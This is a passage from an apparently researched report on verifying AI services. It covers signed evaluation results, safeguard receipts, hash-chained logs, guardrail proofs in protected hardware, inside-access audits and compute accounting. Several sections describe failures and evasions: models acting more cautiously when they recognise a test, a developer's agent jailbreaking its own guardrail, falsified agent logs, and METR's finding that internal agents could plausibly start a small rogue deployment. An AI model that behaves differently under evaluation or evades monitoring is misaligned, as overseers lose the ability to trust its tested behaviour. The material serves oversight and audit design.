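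Sable, which proves whole replies from open models, avoids the problem of scoring likelihoods. At Solberg's estimated price, proving 500 replies of 4,096 tokens each from a 32-billion-weight model would cost about $32, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave a score unproved for open models of this size.

### The same binding in a public decision

A public agency might use a model to help score grant applications. If applicants knew exactly how it scored them, they could write for the model, but a rejected applicant may reasonably want evidence that the agency followed its declared procedure. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a way to provide it:

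1. The agency signs a manifest with the hashes of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software. It puts the manifest in a public log before it evaluates anything.
2. When an application arrives, software hashes the original file. It then strips out hidden text and metadata, which could contain instructions to the model, records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned version.
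3. A TEE loads the model and rubric, and the chip signs their hashes.
4. The model scores the application. Before the result leaves the TEE, the TEE signs a bundle that contains the output, a timestamp, the attestation report, and the hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the model's full input and its output.

An appeals board can compare the bundle with the manifest and the original file without seeing the model's weights. If everything matches, the approved model and rubric produced this output, and nobody changed it afterwards. A human panel makes the funding decision and records it separately.

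The cleaning takes place outside the TEE, so the board should repeat it to check that the software didn't remove an important paragraph. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it keeps the manifest itself, so the paper suggests that a regulator or another independent body hold it. So far this is only a design, with no working system or timings. The design also doesn't show that the rubric is fair, but if someone had published a signed bias test for the same model hash, an applicant could connect that result to their own case.

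### A score for h1 and a service that runs h2

Suppose the outside group from the earlier example ran its 1,000 harmful requests inside a TEE on 4 May. The model answered 30 of them, and the chip signed the 3.0% score together with a hash of the model's weights, h1. The live service's attestations showed h1 throughout May. On 10 June, a customer's software connected and received a different hash, h2.

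The score still applies to h1. The customer knows that this server has loaded a different file, but not how the two files differ. The new file could contain the same weights in another format, or a model that no longer refuses anything, like the intruder's copy at Prime Intellect. The customer should conclude that the current model has no score yet, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the model is unsafe.

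A minor update can make a model less safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights that was deliberately trained so that a single training step on harmless data would make it much less safe. Its safety scores remained much lower after hundreds of steps. Because the fragility was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary updates have this effect. But it does show that a good score for h1 can't guarantee a good score for h2, even if the provider truthfully says that the update was small and used harmless data.

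Separate hashes for the weights and the configuration tell the customer more:

| What the service attests | What the customer may conclude about the 3.0% |
|---|---|
| Same weights, same configuration | It describes this server, within the limits of the test |
| Same weights, new configuration | It describes the same model under other conditions, and the new rate could be higher or lower |
| New weights | The current model has no score yet |
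| Same weights, configuration not covered | It may not apply, because the provider could have changed an instruction or a filter |
| Nothing | The connection depends on the provider's word |

The configuration also includes stored memory, tool rules and workflows. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing an update with these in the form that the developer will deploy, because they can change behaviour even when the weights stay the same. This is hard for an agent that saves notes from each task, because its memory keeps changing and no test can cover exactly the configuration that a customer encounters.

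### Weak tests and models that recognise them

Signing a test result doesn't improve a poor test. South and colleagues accept that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating AI is still at an early stage.

The provider can also choose which result to publish. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. All 27 scores could have had valid signatures. If the auditor controls the test questions, it can count the runs and publish every result.

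A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is a harder problem, because its hash is the same either way. Petrie and colleagues argue that keeping the questions secret stops developers from training a model to behave safely, or to hide its abilities, on known tests. But a model might still recognise an unfamiliar question as a test from its style. Signed answers from ordinary use offer another check. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, a customer who gets a harmful answer can show a regulator that the audited model produced it. Enough such answers would reveal that the model does worse in use than in the test, but only if customers notice and report them.

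### Retesting when the system changes

Products change faster than anyone fully retests them. The simplest solution is to retest whenever the hash changes, and a provider could enforce this by configuring its TEEs to run only models that have a signed score. That seems practical for automated tests. But a strict rule covering the whole configuration would delay urgent security fixes to the serving software. It would be better to deploy those fixes immediately, mark the new version as untested and set a deadline for testing it.

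*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests, to make versions comparable, and on a fresh set, to see how the system handles new ones. It also proposes a simple statistic for the fixed set:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of response that version t gives to request x, such as an answer or a refusal. Suppose h2 also answers 30 of the 1,000 harmful requests, but 20 of them are requests that h1 refused. It must then refuse 20 that h1 answered, so 40 outcomes have changed and D is 4%, although the score is still 3.0%. Someone should read those 40 replies. Some may have changed by chance, so the testers should also run h1 twice to measure how often its response types differ between runs. D can't detect an answer that has become more dangerous, because both versions' responses count as answers.

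Tests that need human experts can't keep up with every update. Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the change. A large shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. For a smaller drift in behaviour, the provider would have to update its documentation, and for a change to a component such as a filter or router, it would have to disclose the change within a fixed period. The thresholds are only illustrative so far, and providers might tune their systems to a fixed set of test prompts. Someone also has to run at least a quick test after each update to decide which response it needs.

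Outsiders could do some of this retesting, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language that could cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want regulators to protect people who test services in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

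## Can it be shown that safeguards actually ran?

A published test can show how well a filter worked on the day of the test, but not whether it was switched on when a customer's request arrived. People often run together three statements about a safeguard:

- The provider's policy requires a filter on every request.
- The filter ran on this request.
- The filter works.

The claims that a filter is required, that it ran, and that it works can each be true while the others are false. A server may skip a required filter when traffic is heavy, and a filter that runs on every request may miss half of the harmful ones. The claims also need different evidence. A policy document supports the claim that the filter is required, and a test supports the claim that it works. Showing that the filter ran on a particular request requires a record made while the system was handling that request.

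### What a receipt contains

The usual proposal is a receipt, a short signed record of what a safeguard did with one request. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, specifies one format, and other proposals are similar. If the law firm's contract passed through a provider's filter, the receipt might contain the following:

| Field | Example | What it tells the firm |
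|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A public key | Which key to check the signature against |
| Time | 4 November 2026, 10:15:30 | When the issuer claims to have made the decision |
| Hash of the input | 8f3a… | Whether the receipt is about this contract |
| Hash of the output | 157c… | Whether it is about the answer the firm received |
| Rule applied | "Content filter, version 7" | Which rule the issuer claims to have used |
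| Decision | "Allowed" | What the issuer claims the filter decided |
| Signature | gXA2… | Whether anyone has altered the other fields |

Chueayen's format has no output hash, so it doesn't connect the decision to the answer the customer received. To check a receipt, the firm hashes its own copies of the contract and the answer, compares the results and verifies the signature. The firm has to get the issuer's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, because a forger could put their own key in a fake receipt.

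Chueayen acknowledges that the signature on a receipt, like any signature, proves only who signed it. It doesn't verify the time, which the issuer chooses, or the name of the model, which is only text. If the filter crashed and the surrounding software wrote "allowed" by default, the receipt would still be valid, although the filter never examined the contract.

A safeguard's decision may also have no effect. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol by an independent researcher, uses separate records for the decision, the instruction to carry it out, the action taken and the observed effect. A signed decision to block an agent's email doesn't show that the email was not sent.

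### How a chain exposes edits

A provider could delete or replace receipts without anyone noticing. Linking the receipts in a hash chain, as with the pieces of a streamed answer, makes this harder. Suppose a provider has 1,000 receipts and changes number 400 from "filter skipped" to "filter ran". That changes the chain's value at receipt 400 and at every later one, so anyone who saved the old final value can detect the edit.

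But the provider holds the signing key, so it can recalculate every value from receipt 400 onward and re-sign the receipts. Someone who sees only the new chain will find nothing wrong. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets operators store the latest hash in an outside system that nobody can overwrite. It also numbers the entries so that gaps are visible. Operators can erase the stored requests without breaking the chain, because the chain covers hashes of the content. This would suit a provider that must delete personal data but keep a history of its decisions.

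### What a chain misses

A chain protects entries after someone has written them. It can't reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated both problems. They studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an agent's model and its tools and also write the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced, but the hash chain passed verification in all 28.

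Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran exactly as released, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one message, SWE-agent rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection, so the logs looked complete. Misleading records were fairly rare across all the harnesses (33 of 365), but a reader could not tell from a log alone whether it was misleading. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework itself.

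Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered records. The researchers changed one item in a copy of each of 115 records and asked people and AI models to spot the altered copies. The best-performing AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a more general limit. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March, and the only evidence is the agent's signed log. If the agent had also sent one unapproved email without recording it, the log would be identical, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether the claim is true. The same argument applies to a claim that a filter screened every request.

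Disproving such a claim is easier. One email is enough if the company's mail server shows that the agent sent it and a complete record of approvals contains none for it.

### Timestamps, witnesses and counts

Timestamps from an outside authority make it harder for an operator to alter past records undetected. In *Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for controlling agents, the operator periodically reduces a batch of records to one hash, and an outside authority signs that hash together with the time. After that, if the operator edits a record in the batch or adds a backdated one, the batch no longer matches the signed hash. The operator can still alter records before the next timestamp, and the authority doesn't check whether the records are true.

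An independent witness can expose a shortened chain. At the highest level of Abak's protocol, a witness signs the chain's length, the number and hash of its latest entry, and the time. If the witness signed for 1,000 entries and the provider later produces only 950, the verifier knows 50 are missing. Abak adds that two keys don't prove there are two independent parties, because one company can hold both.

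*Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. This can only mean that no submitted entry has since disappeared, because Zhao's proof still holds when an independent party stores the chain's latest hash. By contrast, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar system, explicitly lists completeness as a "non-goal".

Sequence numbers help most when someone other than the provider knows how many entries there should be. If the provider has promised a receipt with every answer, a customer who sends 500 requests should get 500 receipts. The customer would notice a missing receipt and could match the others to its requests. These checks wouldn't expose a false receipt, and each customer can count only its own.

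The most useful addition is a second record that the audited party doesn't write. Dai and colleagues kept their own log of everything that passed between harness and model, then compared it with the harness's log in both directions. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records, and 109 of 115 alterations in another set.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an agent uses keep the second record. If an agent booked a flight, for example, the airline would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Creating a receipt was fast in tests, taking about 0.45 milliseconds. But an action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt, a service could collude with the agent's operator, and the log could return only some of the matching receipts.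 Figuera reports that no services had adopted the scheme.

A filter inside a provider's own server is harder to verify, because no outside service takes part in the filtering. The provider could send all its traffic through another company's gateway, but that company might then see customers' prompts. Alternatively, a chip could identify the program that ran the filter and signed the record.

### A guardrail inside protected hardware

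Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system. They work at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls. The system is meant for a developer who wants to keep an agent private but prove to users that it runs behind a particular public guardrail. It works as follows:

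1. The developer puts the open-source guardrail in a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The wrapper starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which records its software hash.
2. The developer loads the private agent. The software hash doesn't cover the agent, so its instructions can stay secret.
3. A user sends a message x, and the guarded agent produces a response r.
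4. The TEE signs a document that contains the wrapper's software hash and the value d = Hash(x, r).
5. The user works out the expected software hash from the public code, hashes x and r, and checks that both values match and that the signature is valid.

If every check passes, the user has good evidence that the response came through the declared guardrail. In simulated attacks, the checks caught all ten changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the response.

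They tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which used GPT-5.1 and ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They also deployed it as a Telegram bot, where other users could ask for a proof in the chat. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, classified messages as safe or unsafe, and the other, Loki, checked factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
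| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the response in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the response in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34%, although these four figures average 30%. Signing the document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took the user five milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the whole guardrail system had to fit in the enclave's memory. The price was still low, at $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month.

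The researchers insist that nobody should interpret or advertise this as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A user could therefore receive a valid proof with a harmful response that the guardrail missed. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also study it to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its guardrail and then presents false advice with a valid proof.

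The private agent may also be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. The researchers suggest limiting the developer's secret part to text prompts, which can't execute anything. They also advise users to request proofs only for guardrails that the wider community considers good practice, since few users can judge a guardrail from its code.

Another gap in the experiment was that Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict, but not which model produced it. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust outside services. A developer could close this gap by running the guardrail model on attested hardware too.

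### Who is proposing runtime records

OVERT's *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026) introduces a broad specification for records showing that controls ran, intended for fields such as healthcare and finance. The company GLACIS wrote the first draft and uses the format in its own product, according to its *OVERT 1.1* (2026). In its *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2026), GLACIS lists three provisional patent applications on related methods and promises not to assert patent claims against anyone who follows the specification.

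A sample OVERT receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the number of rules evaluated (14) and triggered (none), the action taken, and the hash of the previous receipt. The operator and a witness sign it. The prompts and answers themselves stay with the operator.

OVERT has four levels of assurance. At the first, the operator only declares its controls, and at the second it can show that they are active. At the third, it signs and chains its records but also controls the notary that vouches for them. Only the fourth requires an independent notary and an independent assessor. GLACIS's *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* places the company's own product at the third level. That is candid, but it is hard to reconcile with a page on which GLACIS promises customers' auditors "No trust required in GLACIS or your organization." At the third level, an auditor still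 has to trust the operator not to omit events or sign false ones.

Chueayen's receipt format is an individual Internet-Draft, a document its author submitted to the IETF, and is not an adopted standard. The draft expires after at most six months, and the IETF's standard notice says to cite it only as "work in progress". Chueayen works for Aqta Technologies. The draft mentions organisations that already issue these receipts but doesn't say whether Aqta sells a related product.

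Hillier (2026), in *AI Governance Verified*, another individual Internet-Draft, comes from the company Certisyn. It proposes a monthly record of how well an organisation governs its use of AI, and is not about individual requests. The record covers eight areas, including the inventory of AI systems, control of prompts and outputs, and response to incidents. Each area gets one of three ratings:

- "Documented" requires written policies and basic records over at least three months.
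- "Operational" requires evidence that people use the controls, over at least six months.
- "Adversarial-ready" requires evidence that the controls withstand attacks, over at least 12 months.

The overall rating is normally the lowest of the eight. An "issuing partner" independent of the organisation issues the result and records its hash on a public ledger. This looks more like certification than attestation, because a third party decides whether an organisation meets stated requirements. Hillier describes the result as independently reconstructable, but the draft omits the scoring method, so an outsider couldn't recalculate a rating from the draft and the evidence alone. The draft doesn't say what Certisyn sells, but a "protocol operator" would appoint the issuing partners, and any company in that role would have a commercial interest in the scheme.

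*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) addresses a weakness in all records that operators write themselves. Sokolov, a researcher at the Tyche Institute in Tallinn who mentions no product for sale, compares such records to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and hardware attestation to a sealed flight recorder. Sokolov proposes linking the two by including the hash of an agent's recorded action in a chip's signed report of what the machine has loaded. A reviewer can then detect when an action that the log shows as properly authorised took place on a machine running a different model from the one the operator had declared.

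In a small experiment by Sokolov, the checks accepted a report from a machine in the expected state. They flagged a changed model hash as a mismatch and a replayed report as out of date, and they rejected a forged action record. The experiment used a software imitation of the security chip, an invented action record and a stand-in for the model's hash, so it shows that the protocol can work, but not that it would be secure on real hardware.

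### Signatures on a model's reasoning

Some providers already attach a "signature" to part of a model's output, but for a different purpose. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of this reasoning in a field called "signature". Customers send it back unchanged as the conversation continues. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the field is used to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. For some accounts, Anthropic also rejects a request if the customer has changed the messages that came before the reasoning. Google's *Thought Signatures* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini, in which omitting a signature during tool calls can cause an error.

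These signatures let a provider recognise its own output, but an outsider can't check them. McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Anthropic holds the key and the customer's machine never receives it. A customer could send the reasoning back and see whether Anthropic accepts it, but would still be relying on the provider's answer. Even a signature that anyone could verify would show only where the reasoning came from, not whether a filter had run.

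### Do such records replace documentation?

OVERT's introduction says that current rules for AI leave regulators "with documentation instead of evidence". *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, defines a record as documentation if only its author can vouch for it and as evidence if a stranger can recompute it.

This is a fair criticism of questionnaires. If a customer disputes what happened to a request, a receipt signed at the time is much more useful than a form on which the provider ticked "we filter all requests". The provider can't later change its account without contradicting its signature. But the post also treats the record as proof that nobody quietly dropped anything, and a stranger can't establish that by recomputing the hashes.

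Readers also need documentation to interpret a receipt. If a receipt identifies "content filter, version 7", they need the policy to know what version 7 should block, and test results to know how often it succeeds. These records can replace a provider's assurance that a control ran, as long as an independent party can confirm that they are complete. Someone still has to judge whether the control was good enough.

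In Zhao's method, the parties agree on several things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the period, which records count and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "A person approves every external email" might be narrowed to "In March, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the company fell within a permission that a person had already granted." The records may support this claim, contradict it or be insufficient to decide it. If the company has lost the approval log for one hour, for example, an auditor should report that nobody can tell whether the emails from that hour complied. Even complete records can't show whether the person who clicked "approve" understood what the agent was about to send.

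## What can auditors with inside access establish?

A log can show that someone clicked "approve", but an auditor has to talk to that person to learn whether they understood what they were approving. Similarly, suppose a provider's monitoring system flags 400 suspicious actions by its own AI agents in a week, and a signed log shows that staff closed all 400 alerts. The log may be complete and accurate even if nobody read most of the alerts. An auditor with inside access could pick 20 alerts at random, ask the people who closed them what they did next, and look for evidence that they did it.

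Other facts concern parts of a provider's business that customers' requests never reach, so customers can't check them. If a provider runs its most capable model only for its own staff, customers can't test that model with canaries or statistical tests. They also can't find out whether former employees still have working passwords. When a provider releases a model despite a worrying test result, customers can't tell from the announcement whether staff debated the decision for a week or for five minutes.

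*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of how OpenAI monitors its own agents. One employee each from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on the test in July and August. They could read OpenAI's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They reported finding gaps, which OpenAI says it has acted on.

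METR had already made a broader assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. Public information alone could hardly have supported either finding.

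### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for this kind of work. It defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. In an audit, as the paper defines it, a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". By this definition, a group that only tests a public service is not auditing. Neither is a company's internal audit team, since it isn't independent.

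Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier internal tool with broader permissions.
- The auditor tests one configuration, and the company later relaxes a filter or connects a new tool.
- Each component is safe alone but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside an agent that chains many steps together.
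- The public service is secure, but the storage for the weights is not. A thief who takes the weights can run them without any of the company's filters.

To avoid these errors, the lead auditor should consider models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for what its chips were doing may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a training run.

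### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell whether the audit took three weeks or three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, each of which adds to the access auditors have at the previous level. The dates in the last column are estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible |
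|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off; the model's reasoning; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Now |
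| 2: moderate | At least several months | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of chip use and safety decisions; interviews across several teams | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties; compromised chips | Possibly early 2027 |
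| 4: very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't call this an audit, but they count it as one because it gives readers more evidence than the company's word alone.

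At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It might rerun a sample of the company's safety tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model. It also checks that the audited model is the one customers use, using statistical signatures similar to those outsiders use to detect model substitution. This is the first level at which the auditor tries to establish that published test results apply to the live service.

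Brundage and colleagues recommend at least a level 1 audit for all frontier AI, and want the developers with the most advanced systems to reach level 2 soon. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Money doesn't look like the main obstacle. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

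Real examinations don't match the levels exactly. The examination at OpenAI was as short as a level 1 audit, but its access to code and staff was closer to level 2, and it covered a single system. A newer arrangement goes further. According to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, six METR staff now have offices, computers and system access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment team. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. If the arrangement lasts, it could reach level 2. It already meets one condition of level 3, since Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work.

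An audit's conclusion goes out of date, whatever the level. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave fast-changing settings to automatic monitoring.

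Much of what levels 3 and 4 require doesn't exist yet. Level 3 needs software that detects drift in a model's behaviour, and cryptographic records that account for training and chip use. Level 4 needs tamper-evident logs across the company's whole infrastructure, hardware attestation, and laboratories that take sample chips apart to look for tampering. It also needs several audit teams with no shared dependencies, in case one is wrong or compromised. The estimated dates depend on heavy investment starting soon, and they look optimistic, because the same paper calls level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time of writing. The hardest problem is completeness, because the auditor has to rule out small events that could have happened anywhere. For example, an employee can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a safeguard can take moments to switch off.

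### When the developer may deceive

An auditor who trusts the company to be honest can ask for a list of its models, pick a few and study them closely. If the company may be lying, the list may be incomplete, and the auditor can't sample a model that isn't on it. Random checks of a provider's answers have the same limit, because they cover only the answers it recorded.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states with very little trust in each other could check each other's promises about AI. A verifier first has to confirm that the other side described its declared uses of AI chips truthfully. It then has to confirm that there were no large undeclared uses, which means accounting for the computing time of every known data centre and ruling out secret ones.

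The first half of that second task is mostly arithmetic, known as compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and declares that it only answers customers' requests. In 30 days the chips have

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7,200,000 chip-hours

Suppose checked records explain 6,900,000 of these chip-hours, leaving 300,000 unexplained. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, the unexplained time is enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is too little to break a rule against secret training runs above 10²⁵ operations, since such a run would need about 23 times as much. But 24 data centres with the same gap could break the rule by working together, which is why Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make verification harder. They think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

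A company's refusal to grant access can also be informative. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company with something to hide could refuse access and receive a report that mentions only a "limitation".

### Six ways to check a rival's data centres

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, and using several would compensate for failures in any one of them.

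| Layer | What it could confirm | Main weakness | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which work each chip did | A rival may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing | After substantial research |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | After substantial research |
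| Sensors such as power meters, with partial re-running | Whether the declared work is accurate and adds up to the expected total | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers | After substantial research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Potentially any violation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Potentially any violation | Accomplices may lie convincingly | With little preparation |
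| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Third parties can't easily check the findings | With little preparation |

The first layer includes a proposed extension of today's hardware attestation, which mostly describes what software a machine started with. A chip could also log and sign traces of each job it runs, creating a receipt for the workload. For a commercial service, such receipts might confirm that the declared model handled the declared requests. If the receipts covered every chip, they could also supply the checked records in the chip-hour calculation. A verifier could then re-run a random sample of jobs in a data centre that both sides trust.

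Before this can work, someone has to work out how to identify a job when its owner has disguised the code, and how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Chip makers then have to build the new features into their leading products. Petrie and colleagues proposed a shortcut, a separate guard processor that could compare a chip's memory with the job its owner declared. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that, with a lot of political will, engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

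The layers that rely on people are ready sooner, but it's hard to say how well they work. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If five people know, it is about 10%, and a state would lower it further by choosing its five most loyal engineers. Whistleblowing therefore seems most useful against large violations that require many people.

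Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access in their catalogue, and think it can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras straight away. They also describe a simple way to confirm that a site serves customers and doesn't train models. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection could carry text answers but would be far too slow for a training run spread over many groups. To monitor every copy of a deployed model, Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so that they can't leave a data centre, and then watching that data centre closely.

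None of these methods is meant for individual customers. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. They also point out that a rule can be bad even when compliance with it is verified.

### Who pays, and who is qualified

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI companies have started with the same arrangement. Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes a central body for funding and accreditation, so that companies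 would no longer choose their own assessors.

Even if an auditor's pay can't depend on the result, the auditor may still favour the client to win next year's contract. Other professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit could be hard to adopt in AI auditing because there are so few clients, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it may have to be higher. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026.

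An auditor can depend on a company without being paid by it. METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, openly acknowledges how much it relies on companies' goodwill. In its exercise with four companies, any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. Companies could redact non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. Still, an auditor that needs companies to invite it back has a reason to avoid offending them.

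Auditors who work alongside employees face a subtler pressure. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors with a badge and a desk will go to staff drinks, make friends and find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless as none. These concerns conflict, but auditors can interview people without joining the team. Companies could also rotate auditors out before friendships form, though each new auditor would have to learn the systems again.

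Even with inside access, auditors have to deal with models that behave differently under examination. Krywko reports that researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking, which an insider with access to real logs can do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that this finds problems only after they have happened. Auditors probably need evidence from both tests and real use.

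Qualified auditors are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because only someone in the same role can judge the work. Many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. They would also recruit academics and let small specialist groups work under a lead auditor. These are sensible first steps, but they don't produce experts quickly, and a small audit group might still refuse the riskiest work for fear of a lawsuit it couldn't afford.

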